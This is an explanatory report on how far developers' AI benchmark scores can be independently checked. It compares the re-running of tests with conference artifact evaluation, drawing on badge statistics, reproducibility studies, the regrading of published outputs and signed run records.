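# Independent re-running of AI capability tests, compared with artifact evaluation in software engineering

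## What AI developers report and what it means to run a test again

Companies that develop AI models publish test scores with each new release, such as the share of programming tasks the model completed or exam questions it answered correctly. In most cases the company ran the tests itself. In an independent re-run, someone outside the company repeats a test and compares the two results. Computer science has an older practice with a similar aim, called artifact evaluation. Volunteers on a conference committee check the artifacts of accepted papers (the code, data, scripts and recorded outputs behind the results) and award badges to the papers whose artifacts pass. This report compares the two practices to determine how much of an AI score outsiders can check in the same way and how much readers still have to take on trust.

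### Capability reports

A capability report is a developer's published account of what its model can do. Some are launch posts, the web pages that announce a model. Others are system cards, long technical documents that cover a model's risks as well as its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about 40 of them on general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the card in-house, but its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards. Two neighbouring numbers in a comparison may therefore come from different testers working under different conditions.

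OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post from September 2026, contains about forty rows of scores. Five appear below, with the conditions OpenAI disclosed in each row's label or in a footnote.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Disclosed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | None specific to this row |
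| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (changes to existing software) | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.4% | GPT-6 Astra received an extra message with advice on writing clean code |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a desktop computer) | 72.6% | – | 70.2% | Only the tasks that work offline; partial credit |
| HealthBench Professional (health questions) | 63.4% | 58.1% | 56.4% | Length-adjusted scores; for Claude models, GPT-5.4 as grader, and Opus 5 stepping in where Fable 5.1 refused |
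| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | 73.2% | Version 2 of the questions |

According to a general note under the full table, every score is "the maximum at any effort". OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, the interface that outside programmers use, and it warns that output from either may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. The model in the table has a successor, which came out in November 2026 and is presented in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

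### The seven components of a score

Later sections return to one invented case, in which a developer reports that its new model solves 72% of the 500 tasks in a coding test. If the model tried each task once, it solved 360 of them.

The 72% score depends on seven components: the model snapshot, the question set, the harness, the settings, the number of attempts, the grader, and the rule that combines item-level results (the recorded outcome of each task) into one number. Changing any one of these alone can change the score.

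Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, each a fixed version with its own exact weights, the numbers that training produced. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so a model's name does not identify which version was tested. Anthropic states that its figures come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Even models with identical weights can score differently. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights and differ in their safeguards, and a table in R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 at 84.3%. The gap arises because a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, sometimes interrupts Fable 5 partway through a task and hands the rest to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

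Outside testers ran into the same mechanism. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, automatically routed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event. A tester who overlooked those events would have credited one model with another's answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again offers one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone who wants to repeat a score for such a model needs to know which safeguards were on.

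A report of a test score needs to give the question set's version number as well as its name. Vals AI, an outside testing company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026), while OpenAI lists the same model at 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Developers also change questions or use only some of them. Anthropic modified some OSWorld tasks and their grading for its system card. OpenAI used the official settings for the Claude scores in its table, so the two companies' OSWorld figures for Claude models are not directly comparable.

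The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, prompts, tools and limits and collects its answers. In a coding test, it typically lets the model repeatedly open files, run commands and read error messages until the model submits its work or hits a limit. OpenAI reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar environments, using a harness in which it had changed two settings. In the footnote, OpenAI states that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3" but does not name the settings. The extra message in the FrontierCode row is also part of the harness. It told the model to follow the repository's conventions and avoid needless test files, which is roughly what a strict code reviewer would want. OpenAI describes the message as similar to one in its own coding product, Codex, and says it did not optimize the wording for the test. Still, GPT-6 Astra and Claude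 Opus 5 scored a tenth of a point apart in that row, so the message could plausibly determine which comes first.

Settings are the options that stay fixed while the harness runs. The most important is usually reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model puts into a problem before it answers. Others include time limits and caps on tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Vals AI reports using "max" effort and a temperature (the degree of randomness in the model's choice of words) of 1.0. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, another outside testing firm, gives its coding results for the "Codex harness at max effort". OpenAI's note says only "maximum at any effort", so an outsider relying on it would have to run every effort level to find the one behind a given score. Choosing the best of several levels also means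 that luck plays a small part in the result.

The number of attempts can matter more than anything else on the list. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 88.0% with one try at each task and 99.2% with up to four. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores are 55.9% and 68.7%. Extra runs can also be used to make an average more stable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods, lists three runs of each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, five runs of each of 100 questions about long documents, and a single run of a 3,000-question test of factual knowledge. Its Terminal-Bench score is "pass@1", the success rate of a single attempt, so the extra runs do not give the model extra chances.

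The grader, which decides whether an answer is correct, may be a program, a person or another AI model. Terminal-Bench uses a suite of automatic checks that each piece of work either passes or fails. For the questions about long documents, a language model compares each answer with a list of requirements, and the answer has to meet all of them. CritPt, a physics test, has an official grading server, so the tester does not do the marking. An outsider who re-runs a test can normally expect a checking program to return the same verdict on the same code. A language model may return a different verdict, and its maker can change or withdraw the model.

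### From item-level results to one number

The last component, the counting rule, gets the least attention, but it can change a score substantially without anyone running the model again. Suppose the invented developer ran its 500 tasks four times each. The model solved 300 tasks on every attempt, 120 on two of the four attempts, and the remaining 80 never. These records can give three different scores, all of them correct. The average success rate over all 2,000 attempts is (300 × 4 + 120 × 2) / 2,000, or 72%. The score is 84% if a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, and 60% if all four must succeed.

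Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards refused many tasks, so Vals AI let two older Claude models step in as fallbacks and published the scores under two rules. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with the fallbacks' successes included and 79.03% with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. On SRE Bench, where the fallbacks assisted on 195 of 262 tasks, the two figures were 22.90% and 10.69%. A third rule would leave out the assisted tasks, and Vals AI's counts imply that the SRE Bench score would then be 28 out of 67, or about 42%. The same SRE Bench runs therefore support three reasonable measures: 11% for what the model does without help, 23% for what a customer gets from the whole service, and 42% for how well the model performs on the tasks it was allowed to finish.

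Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its new model 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI also pointed out that Fable 5.2's leaderboard score leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The exclusion could have raised or lowered Fable 5.2's score, depending on how it would have done on those tasks.

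Combining several tests into one index requires further rules. Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories. OpenAI's launch post reported a score of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1 of the index. By November, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5, on which it scored the same model at about 57. The two versions combine different tests, so the lower score does not mean that the model got worse.

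### Re-run, reproduced, replicated

A re-run is a new execution of a test by someone other than those who reported the result. The term applies whether the outcome agrees with the original or contradicts it. Computer science has two more terms for outcomes that agree. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes many of the field's conference papers, defines both in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

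A different team reproduces a result when it obtains the same measurement, "with stated precision", using the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. For computational experiments, ACM takes this to mean that an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' artifacts. Using only some of those artifacts still counts as reproduction. A different team replicates a result when it gets the same result with artifacts it developed completely independently.

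Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, a standards body, so that its usage would match that of other sciences. Badges issued up to May 14, 2020 carry the old meanings, and ACM did not change the badged documents. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021, namely that another team got the result with the authors' artifacts.

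In the invented case, an outside laboratory might obtain the developer's 500 tasks, harness and grader, run the same snapshot with the same settings and get 71.6%. If that is close enough to the developer's score, which is a statistical question, the laboratory has reproduced the score. A second laboratory might write 500 new tasks to the same description, build its own harness and grader, and also get about 72%. It would have replicated the score, which is stronger evidence, because a mistake in the developer's software could not have produced both results. Both laboratories would use the developer's model, because that is what they are measuring. The two cases differ in who made the tasks, harness and grader.

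ACM's terms do not fit perfectly. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models. They concluded that their work matched neither of ACM's definitions, partly because the models had changed since the original studies and partly because the available artifacts were imperfect. They also note that research communities use the two terms in contradictory ways and that some authors see no need to distinguish them. Angermeir and colleagues use the terms interchangeably, which is understandable for their purpose but hides the difference between confirming a score with and without the developer's own software.

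### Three things that a reader trusts

Someone who accepts the invented 72% accepts three separate things, and the sections that follow test each of them.

The most basic kind is trust that the developer obtained the number as described, with this snapshot passing 360 of these 500 tasks in one attempt at each. Errors can be innocent, as when a harness crashes on some tasks or a grader rejects correct code. A re-run addresses this kind of trust most directly, provided the outsider can get all seven components or close substitutes.

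The reader also trusts that the number measures what the developer says it measures. If the 500 tasks and their solutions had been on public websites for years and the model had seen them in training, every re-run would return about 72%, but the figure would still overstate how well the model handles new problems. OpenAI examined a similar concern about its own results on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. The company then built a new set from flaws of the previous three months, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. Re-running the original ExploitBench would not have revealed this gap. The gap does not isolate the effect of earlier exposure, however, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

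The reader also trusts that the developer left out nothing important. The developer may have run six coding tests and published only the best result, or tried five harnesses and mentioned only the last. OpenAI's table does include rows in which its model lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, its model scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. That is some evidence of candour, but only about the rows OpenAI chose to publish. A re-run starts from a published number, so it cannot uncover a test whose result the developer did not publish.

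## How conferences evaluate artifacts and how well the results hold up

Peer reviewers of a computer science paper usually judge whether its conclusions follow from the data it presents, but they do not normally check that the data are real or that the software behind them works. Conferences introduced artifact evaluation to do some of this checking. The database conference SIGMOD started a process called "experimental repeatability requirements" in 2008. In 2011 ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, appointed an artifact evaluation committee and gave an "artifact evaluated" badge to papers that passed. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues tell this history in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (2025), which draws on their experience chairing artifact evaluation at EuroSys, a large computer systems conference.

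Artifact evaluation has since spread through software engineering, systems and security research. According to D'Elia and colleagues, machine learning venues don't have it, although they have other initiatives, such as a challenge in which volunteers try to repeat the work in accepted papers. Most of the evidence on how well badges work therefore comes from fields related to AI.

### What each badge means

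ACM has five badges:

- Artifacts Available: the artifacts are in a permanent public archive.
- Artifacts Evaluated – Functional: the artifacts are complete, consistent and runnable, and come with documentation and some evidence that they work correctly.
- Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable: the artifacts meet the Functional standard and are also good enough for other researchers to reuse and adapt.
- Results Reproduced: another team has obtained the paper's main results with the authors' artifacts.
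- Results Replicated: another team has obtained them without those artifacts.

A conference can award these badges in any combination, and most use only some of them. Systems conferences generally award Available, Functional and Reproduced. Mobile systems venues generally discourage authors from seeking the Reproduced badge during artifact evaluation. Software engineering venues focus on availability and reusability, so a badge on a software engineering paper may not show whether anyone has reproduced the paper's numbers.

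ACM leaves the details to each conference. Its definitions do not specify how close a second result must be to the first, or which of a paper's results count as "main". The Functional badge requires complete artifacts, yet many venues, including EuroSys, accept a minimal working example. D'Elia and colleagues describe the outcome as a "hidden curriculum" of criteria that only experienced authors and evaluators are likely to know. EuroSys has responded with checklists that turn each definition into concrete requirements.

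### The process at EuroSys

EuroSys has evaluated artifacts since 2021. Authors can apply after the conference accepts their paper, and they choose which of the three systems badges to seek. In the fall 2025 cycle, they had 13 days to submit an artifact, and the committee then had 20 days to evaluate it.

Authors submit an artifact appendix along with the paper and the packaged artifact. The appendix is a self-contained guide for the evaluators. It lists the required hardware and software and the main claims in the paper that the artifact supports. It also explains how to run the experiments and compare the output with the published results.

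The evaluators are mostly self-nominated graduate students and early-career researchers. Each usually takes on one to three artifacts, and each artifact gets about three reviews. They start with a short first pass called "kick the tires", which lasted a week in 2025. They check whether the package is complete, whether the instructions make sense, and whether they have the right hardware or can reach the authors' machines remotely. If something is wrong, they tell the authors in time to fix it, and the chairs can reassign a review or ask for missing material.

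In the full evaluation, the evaluators run the artifact and vote yes or no on each badge the authors requested. For the Reproduced badge, they check the experiments and results listed in the appendix. They may use their own computers, academic or commercial cloud services, or the authors' machines through an anonymous connection. Authors see each review as soon as an evaluator submits it. They can discuss it with the evaluators anonymously and revise the artifact and the appendix before the deadline to try to change the verdict.

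This arrangement is meant to be collaborative, and it probably saves many artifacts that would otherwise fail because of a missing file or a wrong path. But it also means a badge reflects what evaluators could do with the authors available to help. Someone who downloads the same package two years later usually has only the instructions.

Finally, the evaluators agree on which badges to award. The authors deposit the artifact in an archive such as Zenodo, and the badges appear on the first page of the paper. D'Elia and colleagues saw several cases in which authors accidentally removed scripts or data that the committee had used while tidying up their artifact for the archive.

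### Weak points in the check

Artifact evaluation is optional at most conferences. EuroSys accepted 293 papers between 2021 and 2025 and received no artifact for 128 of them. A few venues are stricter. Formal verification venues require papers about tools to pass artifact evaluation. USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, requires all accepted papers to qualify for the Available badge, but that badge doesn't require anyone to check the reported numbers.

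Conferences also normally evaluate artifacts after accepting papers, so a paper whose artifact fails is still published, but without a badge. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (Treude, Poskitt and Hoda, 2026) describes the same arrangement at ICSE, the International Conference on Software Engineering, where Treude co-chairs artifact evaluation. The paper argues that polishing prose benefits authors more predictably than improving their artifact, because only the prose affects whether the paper is accepted.

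A less obvious weakness is that the authors write the list of claims. The paper's reviewers have already considered which results matter, but they have no formal way to tell the artifact evaluators. EuroSys committees usually award badges after checking only some of a paper's experiments. D'Elia and colleagues report that evaluators asked authors more than once why parts that seemed important were missing from the material. A committee that worked this way would also let an AI developer leave its weaker tests off the list.

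Some artifacts work only on the authors' own machines, because they need very new, powerful or unusual hardware. D'Elia and colleagues call this "baffling" and point out that it raises concerns about objectivity, because the authors control the system the evaluators use. They expect the problem to get worse as more papers depend on scarce AI hardware. Another security conference, IEEE S&P, partly addresses the problem by requiring submitted code to be tested on public research infrastructure whenever possible. Evaluators used one such facility, SPHERE, for more than half of the artifacts. This approach would not help with a proprietary system that authors cannot hand over.

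### What EuroSys awarded

The appendix to D'Elia and colleagues' paper gives the yearly counts:

| Year | Papers accepted | Artifacts submitted | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 8 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 32 | 25 | 12 |
| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 21 |
| Total | 293 | 165 | 161 | 136 | 75 |

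The drop in the last column is partly because many authors did not apply for the Reproduced badge. The body of the paper gives 47% as the share of papers that applied, but the appendix shows that 47% is the share of submitted artifacts that received the badge, averaged over the five years. The acceptance rates in the appendix imply about 110 applications, of which roughly two thirds succeeded. The success rate was lowest in 2023, at 40%. D'Elia and colleagues attribute that dip to overly long experiments, limited access to special hardware and poor packaging, among other reasons.

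The 75 papers with Reproduced badges make up 26% of all papers EuroSys accepted in those years. The committee did not confirm the main results of the rest, either because nobody asked it to or because the attempt did not succeed.

The Available badge has held up much better. When D'Elia and colleagues tested the links in March 2025, 159 of the 161 artifacts were still accessible. One code repository from 2021 had disappeared, and Zenodo had removed one artifact from 2023 at the uploader's request. However, a working link is an easy standard to meet, and they did not run the artifacts for this test.

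### Running the artifacts years later

Other researchers have tried to run published artifacts without the authors' help. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, examined 1,372 ICSE papers from 2015 to 2024 and found 796 with a package that was still accessible and contained something to run. They drew a random sample of 100 from these, spread across the years in proportion to the number available. They sampled regardless of whether the paper had a badge, so their results describe ICSE artifacts in general.

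The work took about 650 person-hours. One author, with more than 12 years of software development experience, spent around 500 of them trying to run every package. A second, equally experienced author retried the 37 packages that had failed and changed the outcome for only one.

Forty packages ran in full, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run at all. Of the 40 that ran in full, only 13 worked without modification. Fourteen of the 40 reproduced the original results and 12 gave different results. The team had no way to compare the output of another 12 with the paper, and the remaining two produced no output.

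Many of the obstacles were mundane. In one package, a missing option in a command caused a misleading "division by zero" error, which took five hours to track down. In another, a circular dependency between Python libraries took nearly ten. Age explains only some of the failures. None of the four packages from 2015 and 2016 ran, but even among the 22 packages from 2024, only seven ran in full. Well-documented packages were much more likely to run in full. Those with all five of the elements that Muttakin and colleagues looked for, including system requirements and instructions for checking the output, did so 86% of the time, though careful authors may write both better instructions and better code.

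If the sample is representative, a skilled outsider could get the full published results from the packages of about 8% of all ICSE papers in that decade (14% of 796, out of 1,372). The other 92% may still be correct, since some papers have no software to share and a package that fails to start is not evidence for or against the published result.

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study of 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The project took an estimated eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing. Code was available for 298 of the papers. The team spent up to an hour getting each package to work and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

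The team could not get 56% of the packages to run. About 20% reproduced the published results, and 4% ran but gave different ones. Most of the rest ran but lacked the inputs or outputs needed for a comparison. One package that was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain output only the word "DONE!"

Olszewski and colleagues could reproduce the results of about 8% of all papers, roughly the same share as in the ICSE study. But in their security study, matching results were about five times as common as contradictory ones, whereas at ICSE the two were nearly equal. Part of the difference may be because Olszewski and colleagues allowed a 5% margin and recorded the most favourable outcome they could get for each artifact. Still, contradictory results were a minor problem in their data compared with code that was missing or would not start.

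### Whether badged artifacts do better

Olszewski and colleagues also tested whether artifact evaluation had made a difference by comparing the share of papers with available code before 2020 and from 2020 on. They found no statistically significant change (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence that committees have no effect. USENIX Security introduced its committee in 2020, but the other three conferences had none during the period, so including them would have diluted any effect. The p-value was also fairly close to the conventional threshold of 0.05, although the team preferred a stricter standard.

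When researchers tried to run artifacts from USENIX Security, evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones, though there were too few for a statistical test. The researchers also followed the instructions that authors had written for the 2022 evaluation committee, and agreed with the badges of 15 out of 19 papers. Most of the disagreements came from software packages that had changed or from files that only the committee had been allowed to open. The data don't show whether evaluation improved the artifacts or whether the authors who volunteered for it had better code to begin with.

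A later study, *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026), tested 97 artifacts from two security and privacy conferences, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. All had the highest common badge, which meant that a committee had obtained the paper's key results near the time of publication. The new team did not contact the authors and generally spent no more than an hour on each artifact.

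In *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, Ballon (2026) reports that about 12% of the artifacts could not be found or lacked essential parts. Of the 85 complete artifacts, 23 needed hardware or software beyond the team's standard setup. Among the remaining 62 artifacts, 43 ran within an hour, and 23 took less than ten minutes of active effort. Three artifacts that had worked during the study no longer worked four months later.

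Overall, 44% of the artifacts with a Reproduced badge ran, the same share that Olszewski and colleagues found among security artifacts in general. The comparison is unfair to the badged artifacts because Mirkovic and colleagues set aside those with special requirements, and the 44% counts them as not running. Among the 62 that suited an ordinary setup, 69% ran. That looks like a real advantage, but almost a third still failed an hour-long test that they had, in effect, already passed. Mirkovic and colleagues did not check whether the 43 working artifacts still gave the published results.

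### Studies that used commercial language models

Angermeir and colleagues studied research much closer to AI testing. They collected 85 articles about language models from the 2024 editions of ICSE and ASE, another software engineering conference. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 initially seemed to have complete and executable artifacts. On closer inspection, 13 of the 18 were unsuitable. The other five could be run, some only after repairs.

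The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500. They considered a published number likely to be reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results. By this standard, they fully reproduced none of the five studies and partially reproduced two.

Some of the gaps were large. One study tested how well language models translate programs between programming languages and reported an average success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python. In 15 new runs, the rate was between about 46% and 55%. The original paper named GPT-4 but no specific version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The hosted model may have changed, so the gap does not prove that the original number was wrong.

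The partial successes also call for some caution. In a study on detecting security flaws, two thirds of the published numbers fell within the expected range. But one measure varied between 50% and 82% across the 30 runs, and almost any plausible published figure would have fallen within a range that wide.

Eighteen of the 85 articles Angermeir and colleagues examined had a badge (a different group from the 18 with apparently usable artifacts). They count 15 Reusable badges in their breakdown but 16 elsewhere. A year after receiving that badge, eight artifacts did not meet ACM's requirements for it. Four were incomplete, three did not work, and one had too little documentation.

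They conclude from this that badges are not a reliable indicator of reproducibility. The Reusable badge does not certify that a re-run will give the same numbers, and none of the articles had a Results Reproduced badge. But the finding is arguably more damaging because within a year the Reusable badge was unreliable even by its own criteria. The cause is uncertain, since the committees' reviews are not public and software that an artifact depends on can change even if the artifact does not. However, a preliminary look suggested that most of the artifacts had stayed the same since the conferences, and ageing software does not explain missing files. Either the evaluators overlooked the missing files or the files were removed in a final clean-up like the ones at EuroSys.

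*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) analysed a broader set of 640 papers and likewise found that badges often indicate that an artifact exists but do not consistently guarantee that it will run properly or remain reproducible.

### What badges are for

Defenders of artifact evaluation can reply that many of these studies hold it to the wrong standard. A panel at HotOS 2023, a workshop on operating systems, took roughly this view. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) summarise the panellists as agreeing that evaluation should ensure that artifacts are available and reusable for future work, rather than verify that exact numbers match. Similarly, D'Elia and colleagues would like conferences to expect the artifacts of academic papers to be available, and later to be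 functional, but regard reproducibility as too elusive to be a general requirement.

There are good reasons for this view in systems research. Performance depends on the hardware, and even room temperature can affect a processor's speed. A researcher extending a new storage system needs the code, but may not care whether the system was 31% or 33% faster than the old one. Some researchers also worry that if readers come to see papers without badges as bad, people will avoid subjects such as new hardware, where results are hard to reproduce. Companies that publish on large systems already in use often cannot share them for privacy or business reasons.

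The EuroSys links support the defence on availability, but the evidence on reuse is weaker. Only 23 of the 97 artifacts in Mirkovic and colleagues' study were easy to reuse. *Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) argues that artifact evaluation has made artifacts more available and improved their quality, but has not yet increased reuse. Downloads were also modest at EuroSys, where the median 2023 artifact stored on Zenodo had 14 downloads by 2025 and the most popular had 189.

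The name of the Results Reproduced badge also weakens this defence, because a reader who sees it on the first page of a paper will reasonably take it as a statement about the results. Conferences that care mainly about reuse could stop at the Reusable badge, as many software engineering venues do.

Keita and Homan point out that the Functional and Reusable badges establish that code can produce results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper. An author could submit working code and report numbers from a different, more favourable run. They want conferences to require signed records that tie each reported number to a particular run. Their objection applies less to the Reproduced badge, because its evaluators compare their own output with the paper's. Keita and Homan also overstate some of their evidence when they cite Olszewski and colleagues as finding no significant improvement in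 either the availability or the functionality of artifacts. The significance test covered only availability, and evaluated artifacts ran more often.

Treude and colleagues propose a different reform, letting the quality of an artifact influence whether a paper is accepted when its claims depend on software or data. Reviewers would make time for this by commenting less on the writing. Treude and colleagues recognise that reviewers may mistake a well-packaged artifact for strong evidence, particularly now that generative AI makes good packaging easy. They also expect AI to take over some of the preliminary checks, and *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) presents a toolkit for such work. D'Elia and colleagues make a simpler suggestion, that paper reviewers write down which results they expect the artifact to support and the conference pass this on to the evaluators. This would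 take little effort, and authors would no longer be the only ones deciding which claims are listed.

Even in the fields that invented artifact evaluation, neither reform would let it replace trust. For about three quarters of EuroSys papers, readers still rely on the authors' word for the main results, much as they did before 2021. For the rest, they rely on a few volunteers who had about three weeks in the latest cycles, worked from the authors' list of claims and sometimes used the authors' machines. Readers generally cannot see the evaluators' reasoning. USENIX Security, for example, published the authors' instructions and the badges for 2022, but did not explain how the committee reached each decision.

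If a few outside reviewers run the code and get the same numbers, the authors are much less likely to have made them up or copied them down wrongly. But Olszewski and colleagues note that because the reviewers run the authors' code, any errors in it will carry over into the new results. If the hypothetical developer's grader accepts broken programs as correct, a committee that uses the same grader will also get 72%.

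## Checking published outputs without running the model

Artifact evaluators normally run the submitted software. An outsider can check an AI score without running the model if the developer publishes the model's answers along with the score. The outsider grades the answers again and recomputes the total, which takes the questions, the recorded answers, a grader and usually very little computing power.

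In the invented case, the developer would publish 500 records, each with the program the model submitted for a task and the verdict it received. The outsider would first compare the records with the task list to see whether any tasks were missing. If the harness had crashed on 20 tasks and the developer had dropped them without saying so, the records would show 346 successes in 480 tasks, or 72%. Counting the crashes as failures would lower the score to 346 out of 500, or 69%.

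An outsider can test each published program again to catch verdicts that the developer's software recorded wrongly. With a stricter grader, the outsider can also find broken programs that the original grader passed. Full transcripts, which contain the model's messages and actions as well as its final answer, allow further checks, such as whether a fallback model took over partway through a task.

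Sometimes the recorded totals are enough to reconcile two published results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Testers calculate it by dividing the model's total prediction error (its "loss") by the length of the text and taking the exponential. For Llama-2-7B, the same total loss on the same text gives a perplexity of 5.47 if length is counted in tokens and 8.79 if it is counted in words. Anyone with the total loss and both counts can convert one figure into the other, but without them, two testers reporting these figures would seem to disagree.

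However, regrading the 500 programs would confirm the 72% even if a different model wrote them, a person fixed some of them, or the developer produced five sets of answers and published the best.

### Blank answers in HELM's records

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public repository for test results, with data on more than 22,000 models. Batzner and colleagues used it to audit HELM, a Stanford University project that tests language models and publishes their answers to individual questions. They re-ran fourteen HELM tests on three small, openly available models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the results with HELM's official records question by question. Some of the problems they found were visible in the official records without running the models.

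The largest discrepancy was in a test of reasoning from facts and rules written in ordinary English. Pythia's official answers were blank and scored zero, but in the re-run its answers contained text and earned low scores above zero. HELM's more detailed files showed that Pythia had also produced text the first time. The harness cut each answer off at the first line break, which is sensible when answers should be one line long. Pythia's answers began with a line break, so nothing was left to grade. The zero was correct under the harness's rules but did not measure Pythia's reasoning.

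The cause was probably how HELM had run the model. HELM appears to have run Pythia through a hosting company, Together.ai, while Batzner and colleagues ran it themselves with different software. They needed HELM's source code and low-level files to work this out, but anyone who had opened the official answers could have seen that they were blank.

Another test measured whether models could tell if two product listings described the same item. The official and new records each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of a common data-processing library had put the product pairs in a different order, so the same random seed selected different pairs. Batzner and colleagues noticed because they matched records by hash, a short code computed from the text of each question and its reference answer. If they had matched by question number,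 they would have compared answers to different questions.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores matched. Some disagreement is normal because the test's settings make the model choose its words partly at random. If a model has a probability *p* of getting an item right, two independent runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 50% for an item the model gets right half the time and about 92% for one it gets right 4% or 96% of the time. The official files also held only one answer to each question, although HELM's settings called for five, and the five-answer score was identical to the single-answer score on every item.

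Batzner and colleagues found no clear cause in the records for some of the differences in Pythia's answers. The model files, the numerical precision or the software could each have been responsible.

### What developers make available

Most published scores come with too little material for an audit like this. Batzner and colleagues describe item-level data as rare, but their repository includes item-level results for 69 models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and for 55 models on the 350 items of JudgeBench.

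Published results usually omit at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the limit on answer length. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 102,000 published results into some 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, and found at least one basic setting missing in 96.5% of these combinations. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outside tester had reported a score. On average, the outside testers' entries had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' entries had 0.0%. Some developers may have disclosed settings in a footnote that never reached the database, so the 0.0% probably understates what they disclosed. The study also counted settings rather than released answers, so it does not show how many developers publish item-level results.

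The large releases of checkable output from leading developers have been in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic's models have produced very long Lean proofs of two famous theorems. These releases let outsiders check finished work, but item-level results on a fixed test would also include the questions the model got wrong.

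### Signing the record during the run

Regrading would be more informative if outsiders knew that the recorded answers came from a real run and that nobody had changed them since. Keita and Homan want conferences to require signed records for this purpose. They call the property "nonrepudiation", a term from computer security. It means that an author can neither alter nor deny the record of what a computation produced.

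Keita and Homan built a tool, K-Veritas, that makes the record while the experiment is running. The researcher adds a short prefix to the usual command. K-Veritas then hashes the program files, captures everything the program prints, picks out the reported numbers and samples processor, memory and graphics card use every second. At the end, it reduces the whole record to a 64-character hash and sends that to a separate service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. The service does not receive the data, so the method could work for tests with secret questions.

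Keita and Homan state the guarantee as a probability. Let *R* be the record K-Veritas made and *R*\* a different record that someone tries to pass off with a signature *σ*\*. Then

Pr[*R*\* passes verification with *σ*\*, and *R*\* ≠ *R*] ≤ *ε*(signature) + *ε*(hash),

where the two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. An author who changes a score after the run, edits the log or invents a number without running anything will therefore have no valid record to match the paper.

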